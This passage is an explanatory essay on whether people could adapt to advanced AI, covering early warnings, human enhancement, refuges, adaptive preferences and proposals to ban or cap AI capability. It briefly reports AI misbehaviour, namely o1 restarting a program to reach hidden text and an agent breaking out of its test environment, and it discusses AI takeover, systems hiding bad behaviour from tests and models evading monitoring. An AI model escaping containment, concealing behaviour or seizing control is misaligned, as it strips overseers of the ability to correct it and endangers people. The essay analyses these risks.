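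A warning only helps if people act on it, though. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model restarted a broken program to get at a hidden text, which was a mild warning. OpenAI noticed the behaviour and described it publicly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope, but released the model anyway. This may have been sensible, since no harm was done. Still, it shows that a company does not automatically shut down and redesign a system that behaves unexpectedly.

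Warnings also have to come early enough for governments to act on them. Governments took decades to act on smoking and 13 years to agree on a treaty to protect the ozone layer. AI researchers expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a famous open mathematics problem, but it took less than two. If other abilities arrive equally early, a law passed after the first serious incident might take effect when the systems it was written for are already out of date. Early warnings are a strong reason to expect people to survive the failures of today's AI, but they would protect against superintelligence only if it came gradually or if governments had already prepared a response.

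Warnings from weak systems may also mislead. If a company trained away every visible sign of bad behaviour, it might have fixed the cause or taught the system to hide the behaviour, and clean test results would not show which.

### Whether society is too complex to outwit

Even experts often make poor forecasts about society. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, as the economist Tim Harford recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). The guide by Narayanan and Kapoor gives the example of the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described what AI would be like by 2026. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but those about its social effects were mostly wrong, as he has since accepted.

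If much of what happens in politics depends on chance, even a superintelligence could not predict it well, and a plan to take over the world would probably go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chess is a misleading comparison because it rewards fast calculation, which matters much less in most of life. Extra intelligence might therefore be much less of an advantage in a real conflict than in chess.

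However, a strong opponent can win without detailed predictions. A beginner cannot predict a chess champion's moves, and the champion cannot foresee all of the beginner's mistakes, but both know the champion will win. Real conflicts are less certain than chess, and the weaker side sometimes wins a war. Weaker sides have usually won by fighting until an enemy that could go home decided the war was not worth continuing. An AI that wanted the whole planet might have no reason to withdraw.

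Prediction is also hard for the people trying to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience because governments can't foresee which harms AI will cause. Governments also can't foresee which harms will leave no time to respond. An AI seeking power would face uncertainty too, which could make it hesitate while people were still able to stop it. But if it could copy itself, it might survive several failed attempts to gain power, so people would have to stop every attempt.

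## Could people keep up by enhancing themselves, or survive by living apart?

If laws and institutions change too slowly, people might still try to make themselves more capable with brain implants, genetic selection or AI assistants, or to move somewhere AI's effects do not reach.

### How fast people think and act

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Zheng and Meister counted how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variations that made no difference, such as how hard a typist strikes a key.

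An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, so they evidently rely on this predictability.

The result holds even when finger speed hardly matters. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so recognizing one takes about 65 bits. One record holder recognized the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second, while hardly using his hands.

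| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing a string of ones and zeros | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (average of 17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

The last three rows show that 10 bits a second is a rough figure. Even 50 is tiny next to the 1.6 billion bits a second that the colour-sensing cells in one eye can transmit. The head of the implant company Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in fast brains, also puts the limit below 50 (Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*).

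The rate measures how quickly people make choices, not how good those choices are. But speed matters a great deal for supervision. If a team of AI agents writes a million words a day, someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read one day's output. Zheng and Meister expect machines to take over roads and other settings that people built for their own pace. They compare people in such settings to snails on a highway, and advise them to stay out once machines take over.

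### What brain implants can do

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain and turns them into text, speech or cursor movements. Elon Musk has said he founded his implant company, Neuralink, to give people a faster connection to AI than their fingers allow. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk's brain would communicate at about 10 bits a second, and that he could just as well use a telephone.

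These implants are already very valuable to people who cannot speak. Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, used one at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, according to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026). The system got over 99% of words right in controlled tests, but in everyday use Harrell rated 79% of his sentences as correct or mostly correct and fixed another 13% himself, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026).

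The typing calculation puts 56 words a minute at about 4.7 bits a second, less than half the rate of an expert typist. Implants have become more accurate and easier to use in recent years, but not obviously faster, since Stanford Medicine (2023) had already reported 62 words a minute in research sessions. In November 2026 Neuralink announced that US regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, which will be in people with ALS. A company needs such a trial before it can seek permission to sell a device. Neuralink has had just over 30 participants so far (Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

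*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a better implant could make a healthy person much faster. More electrodes pick up more brain activity, but much of it reflects words the person considered and rejected, or movements they prepared and cancelled. The person still has to choose what to say and check that the computer got it right. An implant also couldn't simply load a skill. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and hearing, so someone else would still have to practise.

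Jiang also points out that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold over evolution while their main rhythms kept about the same speed, possibly because muscles set the pace. None of this evidence rules out a faster stream of thought that an implant could tap, and Jiang leaves that question open, but nobody has yet measured one.

### What embryo selection could add

Parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic differences to predict a trait, so parents could pick the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. The expected gain over an average embryo is roughly

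gain in IQ points = 15 · *r* · *k* / √2

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ, and *k* is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws lies above the average. The √2 is there because siblings differ less than strangers do.

| Correlation between score and IQ | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, typical of scores in the late 2010s | 2.5 points | 3 points | 5 points |
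| 0.45, which one testing company now reports | 5.5 points | 7 points | 12 points |
| 0.57, an estimated ceiling for common genetic differences | 7 points | 9 points | 15 points |

The ceiling comes from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the writer Gwern, which also gives 9 points for the best of ten. The company has not published how it builds its score, so outsiders cannot check the middle row. Real gains would be smaller, because some embryos do not survive and the best one may not lead to a birth. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* advises against routine use even for disease, partly because the scores work less well within families and nobody knows the long-term effects on children's health.

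Few families would be affected at first, since IVF accounts for roughly 3% of US births. If all those children gained 7 points, the average for their generation would rise by 0.2 points. A child conceived in 2026 will not turn 20 until 2046. In a paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New Paper* (2013), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected the combined effects of such gains to be significant but probably not drastic over 50 years.

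They thought the effects could be much larger if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then select the best embryo, grow eggs and sperm from its cells, combine them into new embryos and select again. According to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, this could in theory fit many generations of selection into a few years and raise a trait by several standard deviations. For IQ, three standard deviations would be 45 points. But nobody can yet reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, and the children would still need two decades to grow up. Genetic enhancement could therefore help people keep up only if governments first slowed AI down by decades.

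### Whether a person still adds anything to an AI

Working with AI is the only form of enhancement that people can use today without surgery or a 20-year wait. It clearly makes people more productive than they were alone. But anyone using AI has a reason to keep a person working with it only if the two together do better than AI alone.

In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters, because they were good at deciding which program to trust and when. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing in most games.

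In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mostly in making decisions, while teams did better at creating things such as text. Teams tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. In a trial published the same year, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

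A capable person can make an AI's results worse. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor overrules it on ten. If the doctor corrects four mistakes but overturns six correct diagnoses, the team gets only 88 right. The doctor helps only if most of the overrulings are correct, which becomes less likely as the AI's mistakes become rarer and harder to spot.

These experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's, and many gave people little practice with them. Better training might help. People also know things that nobody has told the AI, such as what a patient wants. Still, the pattern weakens the hope that teamwork will preserve the value of human judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that people with AI will match AI alone at most tasks, since a team can always do whatever the AI recommends, but people who kept up this way would be leaving the decisions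 to the AI.

### Copying a brain into a computer

Brain emulation would remove the biological limit on thinking speed. It would involve scanning a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce how it works, so that the resulting program thinks and remembers as that person did. On fast enough hardware, the program could think faster than any human, and it could copy itself.

Brain emulation is a long way off. In 2024 researchers published a map of the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, joined by around 100 trillion connections. Even a full map of those connections would not show everything a working copy needs. AI might speed up the research, but then highly capable AI would arrive before the emulations meant to keep up with it.

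It is also unclear who would have adapted. If the scan left the original person alive, that person would be as slow as before and have one more competitor. If the scan destroyed the brain, some philosophers would say that the person had moved to a computer, and others that the person had died and left behind a good imitation. People who expect to survive as an emulation are relying on the first view, but no experiment could show which view is right, because the emulation would remember being the original either way.

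In the yeast populations that survived the salt, a few resistant cells replaced all the others. Humanity might count as having adapted in the same sense even if a few heavily altered people or emulations prospered while everyone else starved. The emulations might not be safe either, because a company could copy a good emulated worker as easily as it copies an AI system, and competition would push the pay of each copy toward the cost of running it.

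### What isolation protects against

People who cannot keep up might instead live apart, on an island, in a bunker or on land that stronger parties agree to leave alone. Isolation has protected whole populations before. In November 1918 a ship brought influenza to Western Samoa, and more than a fifth of the population died. The governor of nearby American Samoa kept ships' passengers out, and nobody there died of the disease that year.

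Isolation protects against a pandemic because a virus needs a carrier. It also helps in a nuclear war, since few missiles would be aimed at remote islands, but smoke from burning cities could dim the sun and ruin harvests everywhere. In 2022 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island countries as refuges from that kind of disaster. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu looked most likely to feed themselves. Even New Zealand, which exports far more food than it eats, would struggle without trade, because it imports its refined fuel and many of its machine parts.

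| Threat | Why living apart can help | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | The disease cannot reach people | Closed borders and enough supplies to outlast it |
| Nuclear war | Remote places are poor targets | Crops that grow with less sunlight, and fuel and spare parts |
| Wages below subsistence | People who grow their own food need little pay | Owning land, and courts that protect it |
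| Stronger neighbours who want the land | It helps only if they stay away | Their restraint |
| A planet without livable air or climate | It doesn't | A sealed shelter with its own power, food and air |

The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, have lived with almost no outside contact and attack strangers who come ashore. They keep their island because India forbids anyone to approach it and has little use for the land, not because their arrows could stop the Indian navy. In the Amazon, where loggers and miners want the land, isolated peoples have often lost it despite legal reserves.

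A bunker can replace a livable environment for a while, but replacing one permanently is much harder. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a complex of about 1.3 hectares in Arizona with its own farm, forest and small ocean. Over the next 16 months the oxygen level fell from 21% to about 14%, mainly because soil microbes used it up. The crew survived because the managers pumped in more oxygen from outside.

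### Would AI leave remote survivors alone?

Killing almost everyone is much easier than killing everyone. Some participants in a forecasting tournament on extinction risk argued that, for this reason, an AI takeover would probably leave survivors. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, and a disaster that killed 99.9999% of humanity would still leave about 8,200. Many people live in remote and harsh places that an attack might miss, and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down, because they would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild civilization.

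AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that survivors of an AI takeover would still have to live with whatever the AI did next. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and a pandemic eventually runs out of people to infect, but an industrial economy can keep growing until it runs short of matter and energy. An AI that filled the Earth with factories and power plants could kill people on remote islands without noticing them.

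Living in a cold place would not protect people from waste heat for long. If energy use doubled every year, moving somewhere 40°C colder would delay the same temperatures by less than three years.

AISafety.info accepts that people might survive if something stopped the AI partway, and refuges would be most useful in that case. If an AI system released a deadly virus and then failed to take control, humanity might survive on an island that had closed its borders in time. That is a good reason to prepare refuges, though they would be useless against an AI that had taken control and kept building.

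Surviving by being harmless is also difficult because the things a community needs to support itself could make it look like a threat. Australia and New Zealand are among the places best able to support themselves, but they have millions of people, universities and industry, so an AI that feared a human recovery would have good reason to attack them. It would have much less reason to attack a few hundred people on a small atoll, but they would have no way to make medicines, desalinate water or build a sea wall. If they tried to acquire the means, they might stop looking harmless.

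## Is a loss still a harm if people get used to it?

If a few hundred people on a small atoll gave up industry and medicine to look harmless, they might stop missing both after a generation or two. They would have adapted by no longer wanting what they had lost, whereas Estancia adapted to its wells running dry by hauling in water, so it still had what it needed. Philosophers disagree about whether the islanders' kind of adaptation makes a loss smaller or only harder to see. The question matters because AI systems might one day keep everyone fed and comfortable while making all the important decisions themselves.

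### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable to question utilitarianism, which in the form Elster discusses judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because it couldn't have them, yet by that standard keeping them from the fox does it no harm. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people unknowingly adjust to fit their options. The philosopher Jessica Begon explains in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that the fox would not have been fooling itself if it had deliberately learned to like a sweeter fruit that grew lower down.

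Amartya Sen extended the idea to people who grow up without something and so never come to want it. *Women and Human Development* (2000), by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, recounts one of his examples, a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. A health institute asked widows and widowers near Calcutta about their health. Among the widowers, 45.6% called it ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, although widows in India tended to be badly fed and in poor health. Sen concluded that people's quiet acceptance of deprivation distorts any measure of welfare based on how dissatisfied they are.

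Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in a desert area of southern India whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme taught them about health, they had not been angry or thought of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government, asking for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were more discontented than before, but they were pleased with the changes and would not have gone back. An official who counted complaints would have judged the programme a failure.

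Sen holds that someone who can't get enough food has lost something important whether or not they mind. But lowering one's aims is often sensible. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she sees no harm in having given that up. A short man who stops dreaming of professional basketball has stopped wanting what he can't have, just as the fox did, and he is probably better off. Nussbaum thinks his case differs from that of the malnourished women because people have a right to adequate food but not to a basketball career. To tell whether someone who has stopped wanting something has still lost out, we therefore need a view about what everyone should be able to have.

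### Who may judge another person's life

Outsiders who draw up such a list risk overruling the people they want to help. Disabled people rate their lives about as highly as other people do, and sometimes higher. Many people without disabilities find this hard to believe and suspect that disabled people have merely resigned themselves. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, whom Begon quotes, warns that careless talk of adaptive preferences can entrench prejudices. Other philosophers object to Western feminists who treat women in poor countries as dupes.

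Nussbaum replies that governments should give people options without making them use them. The right to vote, for example, gives a woman a choice she would otherwise lack, and she can still stay at home on election day. Nussbaum also gives people's wants some independent weight, because she thinks politics should come from what matters to people.

Begon points out that people may be good judges of how well their own lives are going but poor judges of what others owe them. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a labourer who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma did not complain, and she may have been as content as she seemed, but her contentment did not make the wages fair.

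### How far people recover from misfortune

Many psychologists have thought that people return to about the same level of happiness after almost any event. To test this, researchers need to know how people felt beforehand, so they use panel studies, which question the same people year after year. In the German Socio-Economic Panel, participants rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) analysed more than 130,000 of these yearly answers from 1984 to 2003. It compared each person's answers before an event with their answers afterwards, including those given five or more years later.

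| Event | Number of people who went through it | Recovery in life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | 500 | Apparently complete |
| Divorce | 679 | Apparently complete |
| Layoff | 1,604 | Apparently complete |
| Unemployment | 2,106 | Little |

The word "apparently" is needed because Clark and colleagues could not rule out a full recovery, which is weaker evidence than showing one. Only 123 of the bereaved were men, so the study could easily have missed a modest lasting effect on widowers. Recovery is also slow. The Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* reports that people take about seven years to get over the death of a spouse, whereas the happiness that marriage brings wears off in about two.

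The contrast between layoff and unemployment suggests that people adapt to losing a job but not to being unemployed. They may not fully recover even when they find work. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004), in *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction*, followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years and found that those who lost their jobs did not, on average, return to their earlier life satisfaction after finding work again.

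A smaller study, *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction*, followed 355 East Germans who were 23 in 1996, when half of them had already been unemployed. By 2016 only 2% were out of work, but those who had ever been unemployed were still less satisfied with their lives. This is weaker evidence because it compares different people, and unhappy people are more likely to become unemployed.

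Disability is the most disputed case. The psychologist Richard Lucas used panel surveys from Germany and Britain to follow people from before they became disabled. One panel included 679 such people, followed for about seven years on either side of becoming disabled, and the other included 272. Their satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations, depending on the group, and then barely recovered. Two economists later analysed one of these panels with a different method and found considerable recovery. A newer British study of more than 9,000 people, *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, also found large falls in well-being when a disability began.

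These falls are hard to reconcile with the high ratings that disabled people give their lives. Clark and colleagues suggest that people with spinal injuries may have been happier than average before the accident, because outgoing people may be more likely to do the things that cause such injuries. People disabled since birth have no earlier life to compare with, which may also raise the average.

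A recovery in satisfaction scores can be misleading. Someone who answers 7 both before an accident and five years after it may feel just as good as before, or may have lowered their standard for a 7, and it is hard to tell which from panel surveys. The surveys do show that people don't get used to everything, since many unemployed people stay less satisfied for years even on a measure that may overstate recovery.

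### Comfortable people who decide nothing of consequence

In one hypothetical future, AI systems provide everyone with good food, housing and medicine. People choose their friends, hobbies and beliefs, but AI systems decide what the laws are, what gets built and which problems scientists study, and nobody can overrule them. This would be an extreme form of relative disempowerment, in which people keep their living standards but lose their influence.

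The unemployment studies suggest that people in such a world might stay unhappy. But someone who loses a job today also loses income, and lives among neighbours who still work. Retirement is a closer comparison in some ways. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2020) describes a study that measured how 18 life events affected 14,000 Australians between 2002 and 2016. Retirement had no overall effect on people's mood, but it made them more satisfied with their lives, and that effect lasted. But retired people can look back on a career, and they can still vote.

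People's forecasts of their own satisfaction are not much help either. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (2015) compared how satisfied people expected to be in five years with how satisfied they were when the time came. People who had just married, become disabled, or lost a spouse or a job made systematic errors, partly because they did not foresee how far they would adapt. Nussbaum notes that people also tend to value things more once they own them. People's attachment to human control today could therefore come partly from already having it.

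All these studies follow people who experienced life before and after a change. Children born into the comfortable world would have known nothing else, like the village women before the health programme. They might well be content, and a panel study that began after their birth would show no drop in satisfaction.

The AI systems might also have produced that contentment. Nussbaum quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in the 19th century that men wanted a wife to be "not a forced slave but a willing one", and had used women's whole education to make them willing. AI systems that ran the schools and wrote the films could shape people's wants far more thoroughly, and contented people would be easier to govern. If the systems had shaped people's wants in this way, people's contentment would be poor evidence that they had lost nothing.

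### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom treats some losses as catastrophic even if everyone survives. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he calls a disaster endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope. He calls it terminal if it kills them or permanently destroys most of their chance to live the sort of life they aspire to. One of his examples is a life sentence in prison, where the prisoner gets food and shelter and may eventually get used to the place. Defining the loss by what people aspire to leaves an awkward gap, because a prisoner who no longer aspires to anything outside would seem to have lost less.

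Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013) avoids the gap by defining an existential risk without reference to what people aspire to. The risk is one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he lists three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilization from which people never recover, and a permanent dystopia with "little or no value".

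It is unclear whether the comfortable world belongs on Ord's list. A world of billions of healthy, contented people surely has more than a little value. But if people could otherwise have built something far better, they would have lost most of their potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) discusses whether to define such a catastrophe by the loss of potential or by the loss of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their likelihood.

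The same change can raise expected value and reduce potential. Suppose humanity has an even chance of a future worth 100 and one worth nothing, so the expected value is 50. AI systems then take control and guarantee a future worth 60. The expected value has risen by 10, but the best future still open to humanity has fallen from 100 to 60. Someone who judges by expected value would welcome the change, while someone who judges by potential might call it a catastrophe.

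The definitions also differ on whose future counts. Bostrom's covers intelligent life that began on Earth, which would presumably include AI systems that people built, so their flourishing might fulfil that life's potential even if humans had become something like pets. Ord puts humanity at the centre, but Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* notes that he does not mean to exclude other animals or the successors of our species. People who expect AI systems to govern more wisely and kindly than humans could therefore accept Ord's definition and still favour handing over control.

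### Did most people ever control history?

Most people in history have had almost no say in the large events of their time. In 1800 only a few percent of people in Britain could vote, and a century later hardly any country let women vote in national elections. Today, one voter among a hundred million almost never changes a result. Yet people without power have raised families, made music and worshipped their gods, and it would be arrogant to call their lives worthless. On this view, a comfortable life under AI rule would resemble the life most people have always had, but with better food and medicine.

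This is a good reply to the claim that people could not live well without controlling history, but a less convincing defence of losing control for good. Peasants, kings and merchants together controlled history, even though no single peasant did, and rulers who ignored everyone else risked revolt. Rulers also died, and their successors could be better. In an example Nussbaum takes from Elster, feudalism had kept people from even aspiring to political equality. Yet by 1928 nearly all British adults could vote, including great-grandchildren of people who had never expected to. If a medieval king could have made feudalism permanent, his subjects might have been as content as before, but all their descendants would have lost the chance of something better.

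It is harder to say whether control of the future is more like clean water or a basketball career. If AI systems were much better at governing, wanting to stay in charge might be as futile as a child's wish to fly. But political power also protects other things. Unlike a man who gives up basketball, people who gave up all influence would depend on the AI systems to keep feeding them.

### Could people adapt too well?

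Whether the comfortable world is past an adaptation limit depends on what people are trying to secure. People who want only comfort would be nowhere near a limit, but those who want humanity to decide its own future would have reached a hard one, because nothing else can take the place of deciding. They could adapt only by ceasing to care, which their grandchildren might do without effort. People could then easily get used to the loss even though nothing could make up for it. That ease is itself a danger, because discontent often moves people to put things right, as it did in the Indian village.

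People can test whether their contentment hides a loss if the change is reversible, but not if it is permanent. According to Elster, people who stopped wanting something because they couldn't have it tend to want it again once they can, whereas wants changed by experience tend to stay changed. Someone who prefers the city when living in the city and the country when living in the country has only adjusted to each place. Mill likewise gave special weight to the preferences of people who had lived both with and without liberty. If people who had lived under AI rule got their power back and then chose to return it to the AI, that would be good evidence that they were better off without it.

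A calculation shows how much the chance to reverse course could be worth. Suppose AI rule has a 40% chance of making life 10 points better in each of the next ten generations, and a 60% chance of making it 10 points worse. The points measure what people gain or lose, whether or not they notice.

| Can people take control back after one generation? | Would they want to, if things had gone badly? | Average result over ten generations |
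|---|---|---|
| No | Makes no difference | −20 |
| Yes | Always | +34 |
| Yes | Half the time | +7 |
| Yes | Never, because they are used to it | −20 |

AI rule is a bad bet if it is permanent, but a good one if people can reliably back out. In the last row, people have full power to back out, but it doesn't help them because nobody asks to. Psychological adaptation can thus make a change permanent even when the law and the technology would allow people to undo it.

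Someone who thinks that only contentment matters would reject the last row, since the people in it report no loss. Also, if AI systems would govern better, keeping control might mean that people go on dying in wars and from diseases that the systems would have prevented. But people who keep control can still hand it over later, while people who give it up for good cannot take it back, and may no longer be able to tell that they would have wanted to.

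## What can be done about harms that cannot be adapted to?

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two years later Congress created the agency that still oversees US air traffic. Many safety rules follow disasters like this one, but if a harm would leave no survivors, or none with the power to change anything, people have to act before it happens.

People can address the source of these harms by stopping or slowing the development of dangerous AI systems. They can also protect the four means of adapting before the harm occurs, as a town fills a reservoir before a drought.

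### Stopping development

Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, was asked how society could become more resilient to AI. He replied that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct, which he thinks could be more likely than not. He expects AI to surpass people in all areas in roughly five years. He wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems, because he thinks other measures might reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level.

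Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban too, and their book describes how one might work. Training the strongest AI systems takes huge numbers of specialized chips, so governments could require owners to keep these where inspectors can watch them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest nobody should have more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods. If methods became twice as efficient every year, one chip could do after three years what eight do now.

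In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) proposed hard limits on the computation that companies may use to train and run AI. Below those limits, companies could keep developing systems that people understand and control.

The best argument for banning superintelligence is that nobody yet knows how to make it safe, and a ban doesn't require anyone to find out by building one. Some developers share part of this worry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His concern is a reason to slow down, though he was not calling for a permanent ban.

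Delaying smarter AI can also do harm that people cannot adapt to, because patients may die during a ban from diseases that AI would have cured. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer might bring abundance they could not otherwise reach. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI and mention new treatments for diseases among the benefits.

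Enforcement is the other difficulty. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

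Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck, since very few factories can make them. But they are small and have many harmless uses. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned the head of the chipmaker Nvidia about chips allegedly diverted to China despite US export controls. Inspectors would also have to find a dangerous project before it finished. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* argues that governments need to know about systems still in training, because a superintelligence would threaten everyone even before its developer put it to use.

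If the United States and China both wanted to ban building the strongest AI systems, they could probably enforce the ban for some years, because few other countries could build such systems without American or Chinese chips or companies. The ban would become harder to enforce as methods improved, so the delay would help most if researchers used it to make AI safer.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

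Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, doubts that governments can keep dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that making good use of "adaptation buffers" would be more realistic and less authoritarian. A buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the point when many people can get it, according to *Helen Toner*, an interview with her on The Cognitive Revolution.

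Suppose a leading company finds that its new model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and that free models will be able to do the same in 12 months. If the companies that sell DNA need nine months to start screening every order, they will be ready in time, but if they need 18, anyone will be able to order the ingredients unchecked for the first six months that free models can help.

Brockman calls a similar idea the "defenders window". OpenAI describes it as a limited period when the most advanced AI can help defenders, before models with similar abilities become widely available. Governments and companies can use this period well by giving hospitals, power companies and software makers early access to the most advanced AI.

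Buffers don't require worldwide surveillance, and they give everyone a deadline to prepare for, but they can be short. The best freely available models are only months behind the strongest ones, and many hospitals take longer than that to replace old equipment. The buffer may also shrink if the cost of building AI keeps falling as Bernardi and colleagues describe.

Toner's proposal concerns misuse, and it is harder to extend to an AI system with harmful goals of its own. A company that discovers its model can design a virus doesn't want to release one, so the discovery does no damage and people can start preparing. A superintelligence could first demonstrate its abilities by causing a disaster. Gaining time to prepare for that danger means slowing the most advanced developers before they build the system.

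### Agreed limits on how capable AI may become

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. In September, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of its test environment, and it said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

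They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point if each company decides for itself when its limit may rise, but he is too harsh if someone outside the companies decides.

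A limit also needs a measure. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before it gets further training. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Researchers also call this the pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words each time.

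Perplexity has an advantage over limits on computation like Aguirre's because it reflects improvements from more efficient training methods, which let a company build a better model without using more computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and complete tasks. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists some of the figures he used, along with each model's score on an index of general capability.

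| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could change the measured loss by training or testing a model differently, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Each company now measures loss on its own code, so their figures can't be compared directly. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

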